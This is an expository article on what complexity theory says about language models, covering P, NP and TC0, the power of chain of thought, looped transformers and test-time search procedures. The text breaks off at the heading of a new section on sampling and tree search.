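# Language models, test-time search and polynomial time: what complexity theory says about their capability

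## Complexity classes and the parts of a language-model system

Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory that computers need to solve them. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers now combine these models with search procedures that generate many candidate answers, compare them, and revise or discard most of them before anyone reads the result. The time needed to produce each piece of text grows only as a fixed power of the length of the text before it, whereas a search through candidates can take as long as its designer allows. Does adding search take a language model beyond polynomial time, which complexity theorists use as the line between feasible and infeasible computation? What does the answer imply about the problems that such a system can solve?

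### Polynomial time

In this theory, a problem is a yes/no question about infinitely many possible inputs, such as "given a whole number, is it prime?" rather than "is 91 prime?". The input length, written $n$, is the number of symbols needed to write the input. A number's length is easily confused with its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a 60-digit binary numeral, which stands for a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A method that divides $x$ by every smaller number therefore needs a number of steps exponential in the length of $x$. Euclid's algorithm, which finds out whether two numbers share a factor, needs only about five divisions per decimal digit.

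Theorists ignore constant factors and small inputs when they compare running times. A function $g(n)$ is $O(f(n))$ if there are constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that $g(n) < c \cdot f(n)$ for every $n \geq n_0$. So $3n^2 + 50n$ is $O(n^2)$, but $n^3/1000$ is not, even though it is smaller than $n^2$ when $n$ is below 1000.

Steps are counted on a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. The rule determines what the head does (write a symbol or move one square) and which state comes next. The machine decides a problem if it halts on every input with the right answer. A Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer with only a polynomial slowdown, so the choice of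 machine makes no difference to what follows.

Polynomial time, or P, is the class of yes/no problems that some Turing machine decides in $O(n^k)$ steps for a fixed $k$, where $n$ is the length of the input. This is a worst-case bound, so it must hold for even the slowest input of each length. An average-case analysis would instead fix a probability distribution over inputs and measure the expected running time, which may be far lower. Treating P as the class of feasible problems is a rough convention, since an $n^{100}$ algorithm is impractical, but it has worked well enough that most of the theory relies on it.

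### One formula, and the class NP

The following formula has three variables, each of which can be true or false:

$$(p_1 \vee p_2 \vee p_3) \wedge (p_2 \vee \neg p_1 \vee \neg p_3) \wedge (p_1 \vee p_3 \vee \neg p_2)$$

The signs $\vee$, $\wedge$ and $\neg$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each bracket is a clause made up of three literals, and each literal is a variable or its negation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause of such a formula true. SAT is the same problem for any logical formula.

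Suppose someone proposes $p_1$ true, $p_2$ true, $p_3$ false. The first clause holds because $p_1$ is true, the second because $p_2$ is true, and the third because $p_1$ is true. The work of checking a proposal like this grows roughly in proportion to the formula's length. Without a proposal, the obvious method is to try all $2^3 = 8$ assignments. Each clause here excludes exactly one of them (the first excludes "all false"), so five of the eight succeed and a blind guess is more likely right than wrong. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ candidates, which is about a million for 20 variables and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300, and perhaps only one of them works, or none. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a better method than trying them all, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, though a bound of that form can still exceed every polynomial.

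The proposed assignment is a certificate, a short proof that a checker reads to confirm a "yes" answer. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time. Put formally, a problem $X$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time test $R$ such that

$$x \in X \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ with } |y| \leq p(|x|) \text{ and } R(x,y).$$

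NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that guesses $y$ and then checks it. It does not mean "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly.

A "no" answer may not have a short proof. If we add to the small formula the five clauses that exclude its five surviving assignments, nothing satisfies it. The obvious way to prove this is to list all eight assignments and show that each one fails, but with $n$ variables that list has $2^n$ lines. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. "Is this formula contradictory?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it.

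Some problems in NP are as hard as any other problem in the class. We show this with reductions. A reduction translates each input of one problem, in polynomial time, into an input of another with the same answer. For example, we can translate the small formula into a question about whether a graph contains $k$ points with no two joined. We draw a triangle for each clause, label its corners with the clause's literals, and join every pair of opposite literals, such as $p_1$ and $\neg p_1$. The question is then whether the graph contains three unjoined points. Any such points must come from three different triangles and cannot include both a variable and its negation, so making their labels true satisfies the formula. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved independently in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. So are 3-SAT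 and thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP inside P.

### Memory, chance and parallel circuits

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a machine can try the certificates one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, even though the search can take exponential time. It also contains problems that seem harder than any in NP. One is to decide who wins a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, the first trying to make it true and the second trying to make it false. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete, as is the corresponding problem for a version of Go on an $n \times n$ board.

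A problem is in BPP if a polynomial-time machine with access to random bits answers correctly, on every input, with probability at least some fixed $p > 1/2$. Running the machine repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the probability of error arbitrarily small. Since language models usually pick their words at random, BPP is often a more natural comparison for them than P, though a language model is not guaranteed to answer correctly with probability above 1/2 on every input. BPP contains P, and theorists know of few problems in BPP that might be outside P. It is not known whether BPP contains NP.

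TC0 is a complexity class for massively parallel, very shallow computation. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) adds the usual condition that a simple rule must generate the circuit for each input length. As inputs grow, the circuits can become wider, but their depth cannot exceed a fixed limit. Multiplying two long numbers is one of the problems in TC0.

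One more class completes the picture. L contains the problems solvable with working memory of $O(\log n)$, which is room for a fixed number of counters and pointers into the input. The classes then line up:

TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

The sign ⊆ allows equality, and no one has ruled out equality for any of these four neighbouring pairs. Even TC0 = P remains possible. Theorists have proved that L and PSPACE differ, so at least one of the three inclusions between them must be strict, but no one knows which.

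P versus NP is the best known of these gaps. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics and predicted that neither people nor machines would settle it within his lifetime. The answer matters to mathematics itself because a program can check a formal proof in polynomial time, which puts the question "does this statement have a proof of at most $n$ symbols?" in NP. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow explained a month earlier in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

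An answer to P versus NP would settle fewer practical questions than one might hope. In his December post, Fortnow allows that P = NP could be proved with an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that neural networks could do perfectly well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, a deterministic system confined to polynomial time would fail on some inputs of every NP-complete problem, but the inequality doesn't determine which inputs those are or whether anyone would ever encounter them.

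### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors go through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The weights depend on how well the vectors match. A second step transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

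One such run over the text so far is a forward pass, and it yields one probability distribution for the next token. The pass itself involves no chance. Chance enters when the surrounding program picks a token: greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random, often from a shortlist of the likeliest. The program appends the chosen token to the text and starts the next pass on the longer text. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given an input $x$, is therefore a product:

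$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that greedy decoding only approximates the most probable text, because the most probable first token may lead to improbable continuations.

Attention compares each position with every earlier one, so for a network of fixed size a pass over $m$ tokens takes $O(m^2)$ operations. Implementations that store intermediate results from earlier passes need only $O(m)$ operations for each new token. Even without stored results, writing $T$ tokens after an input of length $n$ takes $O(T(n+T)^2)$ operations, which is polynomial in $n$ as long as $T$ is.

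A real model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Theorems about transformers usually allow inputs of any length, because complexity classes are about infinitely many inputs. They also let the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, take any value, which amounts to treating the transformer as a computer that can be programmed at will. These results concern expressivity, which is what some setting of the weights could compute. Learnability, which is what training can find from feasible data, is a separate and harder subject.

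### Procedures built around the model

A program can call a language model more than once. For example, Welleck and colleagues sketch a theorem-proving program that prompts a model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then gives it all ten and prompts it to pick the best. Such a program has three parts. The generator proposes candidates; here it is the model under two different prompts. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores them. It can be a program, a person or a model, and here it is the same model. The controller is ordinary code that determines what to call next, what to keep and when to stop. Test-time search is any procedure of this sort that generates, compares, revises or discards several candidate texts before answering. Its budget is the total computation it may use for one answer, as a function of input length.

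Chain of thought is the simplest way to use more computation at test time, and it needs only the generator. The model writes intermediate tokens before its answer, and each later pass takes them as input. On the small formula, it might set $p_1$ to true, write that only the second clause remains, and continue from there. The technique spread after a team at Google showed in 2022 that asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems they had seemed unable to solve, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*. How much computational power the extra tokens add depends on how their number grows with the length of the input.

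In reflection, the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. The controller then feeds the draft and criticism back as input, and the cycle repeats. According to *PRISM* (2026), the version called Self-Refine stops when the computation runs out or the model judges the answer adequate, so the same model is both generator and verifier. Another version, Reflexion, carries written feedback from one attempt to the next. Some systems add outside evidence, for example by running a program the model wrote and returning the error messages. This evidence matters because unaided self-correction often fails to improve reasoning, as *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reports from several earlier studies.

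Best-of-$N$ draws $N$ complete answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. In the notation of *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a question $q$, candidate answers $\tau^{(1)}, \ldots, \tau^{(N)}$ and a verifier $V$, the output is

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau^{(j)}} V(q, \tau^{(j)}).$$

For 3-SAT, the verifier can be a few lines of code that checks every clause and is always correct. Each random guess at the small formula succeeds with probability 5/8, so four guesses all fail only about 2 per cent of the time. Few questions have such a reliable verifier. More often, $V$ is a trained network that estimates correctness and can accept wrong answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many uses have no strong verifier.

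Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, does not use a verifier. The controller samples $N$ chains of thought, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer, even if it lacks a majority. It may stop early once the answers agree strongly enough. Voting works well for questions with a single short answer, such as whether the formula is satisfiable. It works rather badly for finding a satisfying assignment, because the small formula has five, which would split the vote. A mixed procedure first removes the candidates that a verifier rejects and then counts the votes.

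Tree search applies the verifier before an answer is complete. The generator proposes several possible next steps, the verifier scores each partial solution, and the controller extends the promising ones, drops the rest, and returns to an earlier branch when a line fails. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines the score of a line of reasoning as the product of the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, given that all earlier steps were. Three steps at 0.9 each therefore score about 0.73. A branch may also be a revision of a complete draft, as in Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine, which *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reviews. For the small formula, the tree has one level per variable and eight leaves. Once $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both false, the first clause forces $p_3$ to be true, so the controller can cut the branch where $p_3$ is false.

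## What one forward pass and a chain of thought can compute

Every search procedure consists of forward passes with ordinary code between them, so we begin with a single pass, in which the model reads a question and must give the answer as its next token. We then let the model write a chain of thought before it answers.

### Why a single pass stays in TC0

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, regardless of input length. It does many computations in parallel within each layer, but runs the layers one after another. A forward pass therefore takes the same number of consecutive steps for a ten-word question as for a ten-thousand-word one.

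To turn this observation into a theorem, we must fix how many bits each number inside the network may have. Unlimited precision is unrealistic, but with a constant number of bits the network cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input of $n$ tokens, because a weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero when $n$ is large. The usual compromise is the log-precision transformer, whose numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits, enough to store a position in the text or a count of tokens.

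The proof that such a network stays in TC0 replaces its parts with circuits. Multiplying or adding two short numbers takes a small circuit of constant depth. An attention step needs these operations for every pair of positions, but the pairs are independent, so their circuits can run in parallel, which increases the size but not the depth. The network must then average information from up to $n$ positions. This step requires majority gates because it adds $n$ numbers at constant depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the last step as stitching together the circuits for successive layers. The whole circuit has constant depth because there are a constant number of layers, each of constant depth.

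Early proofs add all the numbers exactly and round once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a very small number format in which $(1+4)+5$ comes to 10 but $1+(4+5)$ comes to 8, because the format has no 9 and rounds it down. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves the TC0 bound with rounding after each addition for fixed-point numbers, but leaves it open for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision. It also shows that constant precision shrinks the class to AC0, which has the same circuits as TC0 but without majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s), and the proof relies on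 no unproved assumption. A constant-precision transformer that answers without a chain of thought must therefore fail at parity on long enough strings.

The TC0 bound implies unconditionally that a log-precision transformer cannot solve PSPACE-complete problems in a single pass, because TC0 lies inside L, which is provably smaller than PSPACE. One such problem is deciding who wins a game in which two players take turns setting a formula's variables. For problems within P, the limits that follow from the bound depend on unproved assumptions, and they concern problems that seem to need many steps in sequence. One example is to decide whether five cups in a row all end up where they started after a list of $n$ shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. A finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in, can follow the cups with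 120 states, one for each possible order. It needs $n$ updates, each starting from the result of the one before. A transformer with 30 layers has no obvious way to do this for a million shuffles in a single pass.

The cup problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth $O(\log n)$ and at most two inputs per gate. "Complete" has the same sense as in NP-complete, except that very shallow circuits must be able to compute the reductions. NL is the version of L in which the machine may guess. Its standard complete problem is directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether we can get from one town to another on a given list of one-way roads. A complete problem for P is the satisfiability of Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one variable without a "not".

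| Problem | Complete for | One pass cannot solve it in general if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating finite automata | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Directed graph connectivity | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Horn satisfiability | P | TC0 ≠ P |

Because the classes nest (TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P), TC0 ≠ NC1 would imply the other two inequalities. Most theorists believe TC0 ≠ NC1, though nobody has proved it. "In general" means that the theorem concerns one network and graphs of every size, so a large enough network may still get every graph of up to fifty towns right.

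### Bounds for a chain of given length

Now let the model write intermediate tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how its power depends on their number. Write $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ for the class of problems that some log-precision transformer solves after writing $t(n)$ tokens on inputs of length $n$. Write $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ and $\mathrm{SPACE}(s(n))$ for what Turing machines can do in $O(t(n))$ steps or with $O(s(n))$ squares of tape. Then

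$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n),$$

$$\mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2),$$

where the tilde means that we ignore logarithmic factors.

The upper bound on time comes from counting the operations in a pass. With stored intermediate results, $n+t$ tokens take at most $(n+t)^2$ comparisons between positions. Each comparison is arithmetic on numbers of $O(\log(n+t))$ bits and takes time at most a power of $\log(n+t)$. Since $(n+t)^2 \le 2(n^2+t^2)$, the total time is at most $n^2+t^2$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If $t$ is polynomial in $n$, so is the total time. The bound holds for any weights, however they were trained.

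The bound on memory comes from a simulation that saves memory by storing only the tokens written so far and computing each pass from scratch. A single pass is in TC0, and therefore in L, so it needs only logarithmic working memory, which the simulation can reuse for the next token.

For a chain of logarithmic length, say $10\log n$ tokens, the memory bound is $O(\log n)$. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore placed such chains in L and thought they might solve some problems complete for L. Li and colleagues, again assuming fixed-point numbers, later tightened the bound to TC0, which rules this out unless TC0 = L. Their proof uses a circuit with a separate branch for every possible chain. If each token is a single bit, there are $2^{10\log_2 n} = n^{10}$ possible chains, a polynomial number. Each branch checks, for all positions at once, that the transformer would have written that token after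 the preceding ones. Exactly one branch passes every check, and the circuit outputs that branch's answer. The checks run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. A larger vocabulary raises the exponent, so the number of branches is still polynomial but quickly becomes impractical. With 100,000 possible tokens, a chain of ten tokens already needs $10^{50}$ branches.

With a linear chain of $O(n)$ tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by writing down the state after each input symbol, so it can track the five cups. It can also do anything a Turing machine does in linear time. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a linear chain solves problems that a logarithmic chain cannot. But every problem it solves must be solvable in linear memory and in roughly quadratic time. Merrill and Sabharwal apply the time limit to context-free languages, the formal grammars that describe nested structures such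 as brackets within brackets. Linear chains can recognise all of these languages only if there is a parsing method that runs in about $n^2$ steps, which would be faster than the best general methods known.

With $O(n^2)$ tokens, a transformer can solve directed graph connectivity by depth-first search. If we allow any polynomial number of tokens, the lower and upper bounds meet, and transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. This was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. The network and the polynomial depend on the problem, so the result does not mean that one network solves everything in P. The polynomial may also be too large to use, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that polynomially many passes of a large model will often be impractical.

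All of this assumes greedy decoding; for sampled tokens, the comparison is with BPP instead of P.

### Simulating a Turing machine

To prove TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t), Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that uses its chain of thought in place of the Turing machine's tape. It writes one token per step of the machine, recording only the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. Writing out the whole tape after every step would take far more than $t$ tokens.

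To produce the next token, the network needs the current state and the symbol under the head. The state is in the latest token. The symbol takes three operations:

1. Add up all the head moves so far, which gives the current cell.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was on that cell.
3. Read off the symbol written at that step.

If the head has never been on the cell before, the symbol there is whatever the tape held at the start.

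Consider a toy machine that adds one to the two-digit binary number 01 and then reports whether the result is even. Call the cell with the last digit 0 and the cell to its left −1. The head starts on cell 0 in a state called "carry". In that state the machine turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left, or turns a 0 into a 1, moves back to the right and enters the state "check". (A published construction would keep the input on a separate tape; one tape keeps the example short.)

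| Step | Current cell | Last visit to that cell | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none, so use the input | 1 | carry; write 0; move −1 |
| 2 | −1 | none, so use the input | 0 | check; write 1; move +1 |
| 3 | 0 | step 1 | 0 | accept; write 0; stay |

At step 3, the moves so far are −1 and +1, which sum to 0, so the head is back on the last digit. That digit was 1 in the input, but step 1 overwrote it with a 0. The tape now holds 10, which is two in binary, so the right answer is "even". A network that read that digit from the original input would answer "odd".

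To carry out the first two operations, a transformer must check whether the current cell number $h$ at position $i$ equals the cell number at an earlier position $j$. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so position $i$ can obtain $h/i$ but not $h$ itself. Position $j$ likewise has its own cell number divided by $j$. Because the denominators differ, comparing these two fractions directly doesn't show whether the cell numbers are equal.

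Merrill and Sabharwal remove them with what they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation is a routine operation in transformers that shifts a vector's entries so that their mean is zero and then scales the vector to a standard length. Apply it to four numbers chosen to have mean zero already:

$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{(x,\;y,\;-x,\;-y)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2y^2}}.$$

Multiplying both $x$ and $y$ by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged. Since the network can also compute $1/i$, it can form $\phi(h/i,\,1/i)$, which equals $\phi(h,1)$. The denominator has gone. To compare two cells $q$ and $k$, attention takes the inner product of their hashes:

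$$\phi(q,1)\cdot\phi(k,1) = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}.$$

This is 1 if $q=k$ and less than 1 otherwise, because $(q^2+1)(k^2+1)$ exceeds $(qk+1)^2$ by $(q-k)^2$. At step 3 of the example, the query for cell 0 scores 1 against step 1 and $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$ against step 2, so attention selects step 1.

When the head has visited a cell several times, all those visits score 1 and the network must choose the latest, so the construction adds a small bonus that grows with position. The bonus must be smaller than the gap between the scores of a match and a mismatch. That gap shrinks far from the start, where neighbouring cells have very similar hashes. At cell $i$ it can be as small as about $1/(2i^4)$, which is $5\times10^{-13}$ at cell 1000. Logarithmic precision is enough to represent this gap, since it takes only about $4\log_2 i$ bits, but 32-bit numbers are not precise enough.

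The construction also idealises the transformer in three ways. It uses saturated attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and gives the rest zero, whereas softmax in real models gives every position some weight. It uses strict causal masking, which lets a position attend to earlier positions but not to itself, because otherwise the current position would always be the latest match for its own cell. And it uses projected pre-norm, which lets the network normalise a selected part of a vector, where standard models normalise the whole. The upper bounds, including the one that keeps polynomial chains within P, hold with or without these changes, but the result that such chains reach all of P depends on them.

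Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for transformers with constant precision, which they had evaluate a circuit instead of simulating a Turing machine. Each token is the output of one gate, attention fetches the values of that gate's two inputs, and the position encoding specifies which gate comes next. A circuit with $T$ gates thus takes about $T$ tokens. However, each input length needs its own circuit and therefore its own network. The resulting class, P/poly, is larger than P and contains some problems that no computer program can solve, because the circuits need not be generated by any program. The proof shows that writing tokens helps because an intermediate result can go through only as many further operations within a pass as there are layers left. Once the model has written the result as a token, the next pass can start from it at the bottom layer.

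The same paper reports experiments with small transformers trained from scratch on four tasks. On sequences of five-element permutations, which is the cup problem, low-depth models without a chain of thought were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than picking one of five positions at random. Models that learned to write out the partial results solved the task. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models could handle sequences of reasonable length without a chain of thought if their training included the partial sums as labels. The theory predicts this contrast, but an experiment on short sequences cannot by itself separate what a network could compute from what it learned.

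### Chains without a limit

If the chain of thought can be arbitrarily long, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for any problem a computer can solve, some transformer generates a chain that eventually reaches the answer. The early proofs all relied on some form of hard attention, which ignores every position except the best-scoring ones. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proved the result for softmax attention, which real models use.

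Softmax attention is poor at picking out a single position in a long text but good at measuring how often a token occurs. Jiang and colleagues therefore simulate counter machines, which have a few counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero, and which are as powerful as Turing machines. Each token in the chain names the rule the machine has just applied, so the network can recover every counter's value by counting tokens. To test whether a string has an even number of a's, for example, the machine subtracts two until nothing is left. Given six a's, the model writes "subtract two" three times, then computes $6-2\times3=0$ and accepts.

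This works when only the number of each letter matters, or when the letters come in a fixed order. It fails for arbitrary strings, and palindromes are a counterexample. Jiang and colleagues remove this limitation with relative positional encodings, which adjust attention between two tokens according to their relative positions. Their model first pads the text with dummy tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes where each letter of the input occurs. For an input of 20 letters, this takes more than two million tokens.

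Such a construction shows little beyond what is possible in principle. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares it with others and finds that it needs exponentially many tokens, and precision that grows in proportion to $t$, to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. It therefore does not show that softmax transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve every problem in P, and Jiang and colleagues leave the connection to time classes for future work.

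Brösamle and Eckstein's softmax construction needs only $O(t)$ tokens and tolerates coarse rounding, but the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it must handle. They estimate that the commonly used 16-bit format would suffice for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas rounding can break the older log-precision constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. They also trained small transformers to imitate a depth-first search on Sudoku puzzles. The models failed beyond a certain chain length. Making them bigger helped, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, which supports treating size rather than precision as the resource that grows with the length of the computation.

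What a transformer can compute depends on how much it may write, even though the forward pass stays the same. If it may write $2^n$ short passages, it can try every assignment to a formula with $n$ variables and so decide SAT. With no limit, it is Turing-complete and can run any program, including programs that never halt. The claim that language models are confined to P therefore holds only for models with a polynomial budget, not for the architecture in general, and anyone who makes it has to state the budget. Whether budgets beyond a fixed context window make sense for finished models is a separate question.

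Unlimited tokens do not guarantee this power. Ahvonen and colleagues studied encoder–decoder transformers, the original design in which one network reads the input and another writes the output, with fixed-size floating-point numbers and no information about position. Even with unlimited output, such a model can recognise only properties that depend on how many times each token appears in the input, counted up to a fixed cap. It can tell whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's. If its output never ends, it eventually repeats a single cycle in which no token occurs twice. This is because repeatedly adding the same small number in a fixed format soon stops changing the total. Real models have positional information, so the result does not describe them directly, but it shows that the Turing-completeness theorems depend on positional information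 and precision as well as on the length of the chain.

### How short a chain can be

One token per Turing-machine step is enough, but such a chain may be longer than necessary. A Turing machine takes about $n$ steps in the worst case to decide whether $n$ bits include a 0, while a transformer needs no chain at all, since a single attention head can check every position at once. For several other basic problems, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that chains cannot be short. Its theorems don't depend on unproved conjectures, but they do assume unique hard attention, where each head draws on exactly one position.

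Parity shows how the proof works. The proof first fixes some of the input bits so that every vector the network computes from the input depends on at most $c$ of the bits still free, where $c$ does not grow with $n$. With $H$ heads and $L$ layers, fixing at most $c \cdot H \cdot L$ more bits then determines one token of the chain, and the proof repeats this step for each token. If the chain grew more slowly than $n$, this would determine the whole chain, including the answer, while a large share of the input bits was still free. That is impossible, because flipping any one free bit changes the parity. The chain must therefore have at least some fixed fraction of $n$ tokens, so the natural method, which writes the running parity after each bit, is as short as possible up to a constant factor.

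The same technique gives linear lower bounds for the median of a list and for the middle digit of a product. Multiplying two $N$-digit numbers by the method taught in school would take about $N^2$ tokens. Amiri and colleagues found a chain of $O(N\log N)$ tokens, based on the Fourier transform, which nearly matches the lower bound. Graph connectivity needs a chain about as long as the list of edges. A problem that a finite automaton can solve either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain that grows at least linearly.

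Some researchers have found that filler tokens, such as dots, can help, presumably because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. But to compute parity with unique hard attention, the network would need a chain of dots longer than any polynomial in the input length, although a chain of linear length suffices if the tokens carry intermediate results.

Experiments agreed fairly closely with the parity bound. The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with a shortened chain that kept only every $k$-th running parity. Training succeeded up to about $k=3$. Two reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, were also tested on parity and multiplication, and their chains grew at least linearly with input length.

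The lower bounds hold for a weaker model than the one Li and colleagues studied. They showed that log-precision transformers can in principle solve everything in TC0 without a chain if their vectors may grow with the input, and TC0 includes parity, the median and multiplication. Someone might therefore design a transformer that escapes the bounds, but training results count against this. Transformers have persistently failed to learn parity on long inputs without a chain, and earlier work by two of the researchers who proved the lower bounds traces this to the fact that every bit can change the answer. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any kind of transformer has short chains for these tasks that it can also learn. Their bounds are for the worst case, so a typical input might need a shorter chain.

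### Passing vectors instead of tokens

A chain of thought reduces the result of each pass to one token. Latent thought instead feeds the network's vectors straight back in. In a looped transformer, the output vectors for every position become the input to the next round, and the model writes no tokens until the last round is finished. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) sets out the advantages of each method.

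Combining 64 shuffles of the cups into one takes 63 operations, and a straightforward chain of thought writes one result per token. A looped transformer can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in six rounds. In general, the chain's length grows with the number of operations in a computation, while the number of rounds grows only with the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another.

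Let TC$^k$ be the class defined like TC0 but with circuits of depth $O(\log^k n)$. Looped transformers with $O(\log^k n)$ rounds solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$ if their size may grow polynomially with the input. A chain of thought with the same number of steps can only solve problems in TC$^{k-1}$, because the earlier guessing argument lets a constant-depth circuit replace any stretch of $\log n$ tokens, so a circuit of depth $O(\log^{k-1} n)$ can replace the whole chain. If TC$^{k-1}$ ≠ TC$^k$, latent thought is therefore strictly stronger for that number of steps. For instance, with $k=1$, $O(\log n)$ rounds are enough to solve graph connectivity, but $O(\log n)$ tokens are enough only if connectivity is in TC0.

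Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Looped, 4 rounds | Looped, 8 rounds | Chain, 16 steps | Chain, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

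Looped models reached high accuracy in far fewer rounds than chain of thought needed tokens. The comparison somewhat favors them, because each round recomputes every position, while each new token requires computing only one. Xu and Sato reply that a round and a token take similar time on current hardware, which is partly idle when a model writes one token at a time. Given enough steps, chain of thought surpassed the looped model on connectivity and edit distance. Latent thought also stays within polynomial time, since running a polynomial-size network for a polynomial number of rounds takes a polynomial amount of work.

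Xu and Sato find that, with polynomially many steps, chain of thought has an advantage over latent thought because it can use randomness. A model that samples its intermediate tokens can run a randomised algorithm as it reasons. In their definition of latent thought, the rounds are deterministic and chance enters only when the model emits a token of the answer. For example, fast randomised methods can estimate, to any desired accuracy, how many assignments satisfy a formula made of several "and" conditions joined by "or", and no known deterministic method does as well. If randomised approximation can solve more problems of this type than deterministic approximation, then chains of thought can estimate quantities, and sample from distributions, that latent thought cannot. That assumption is less secure than the others in this section, because many theorists expect that randomness adds nothing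 essential to polynomial-time computation. If they are right, deterministic methods could replace the randomised ones and the advantage would disappear.

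## What repeated sampling, reflection and tree search add

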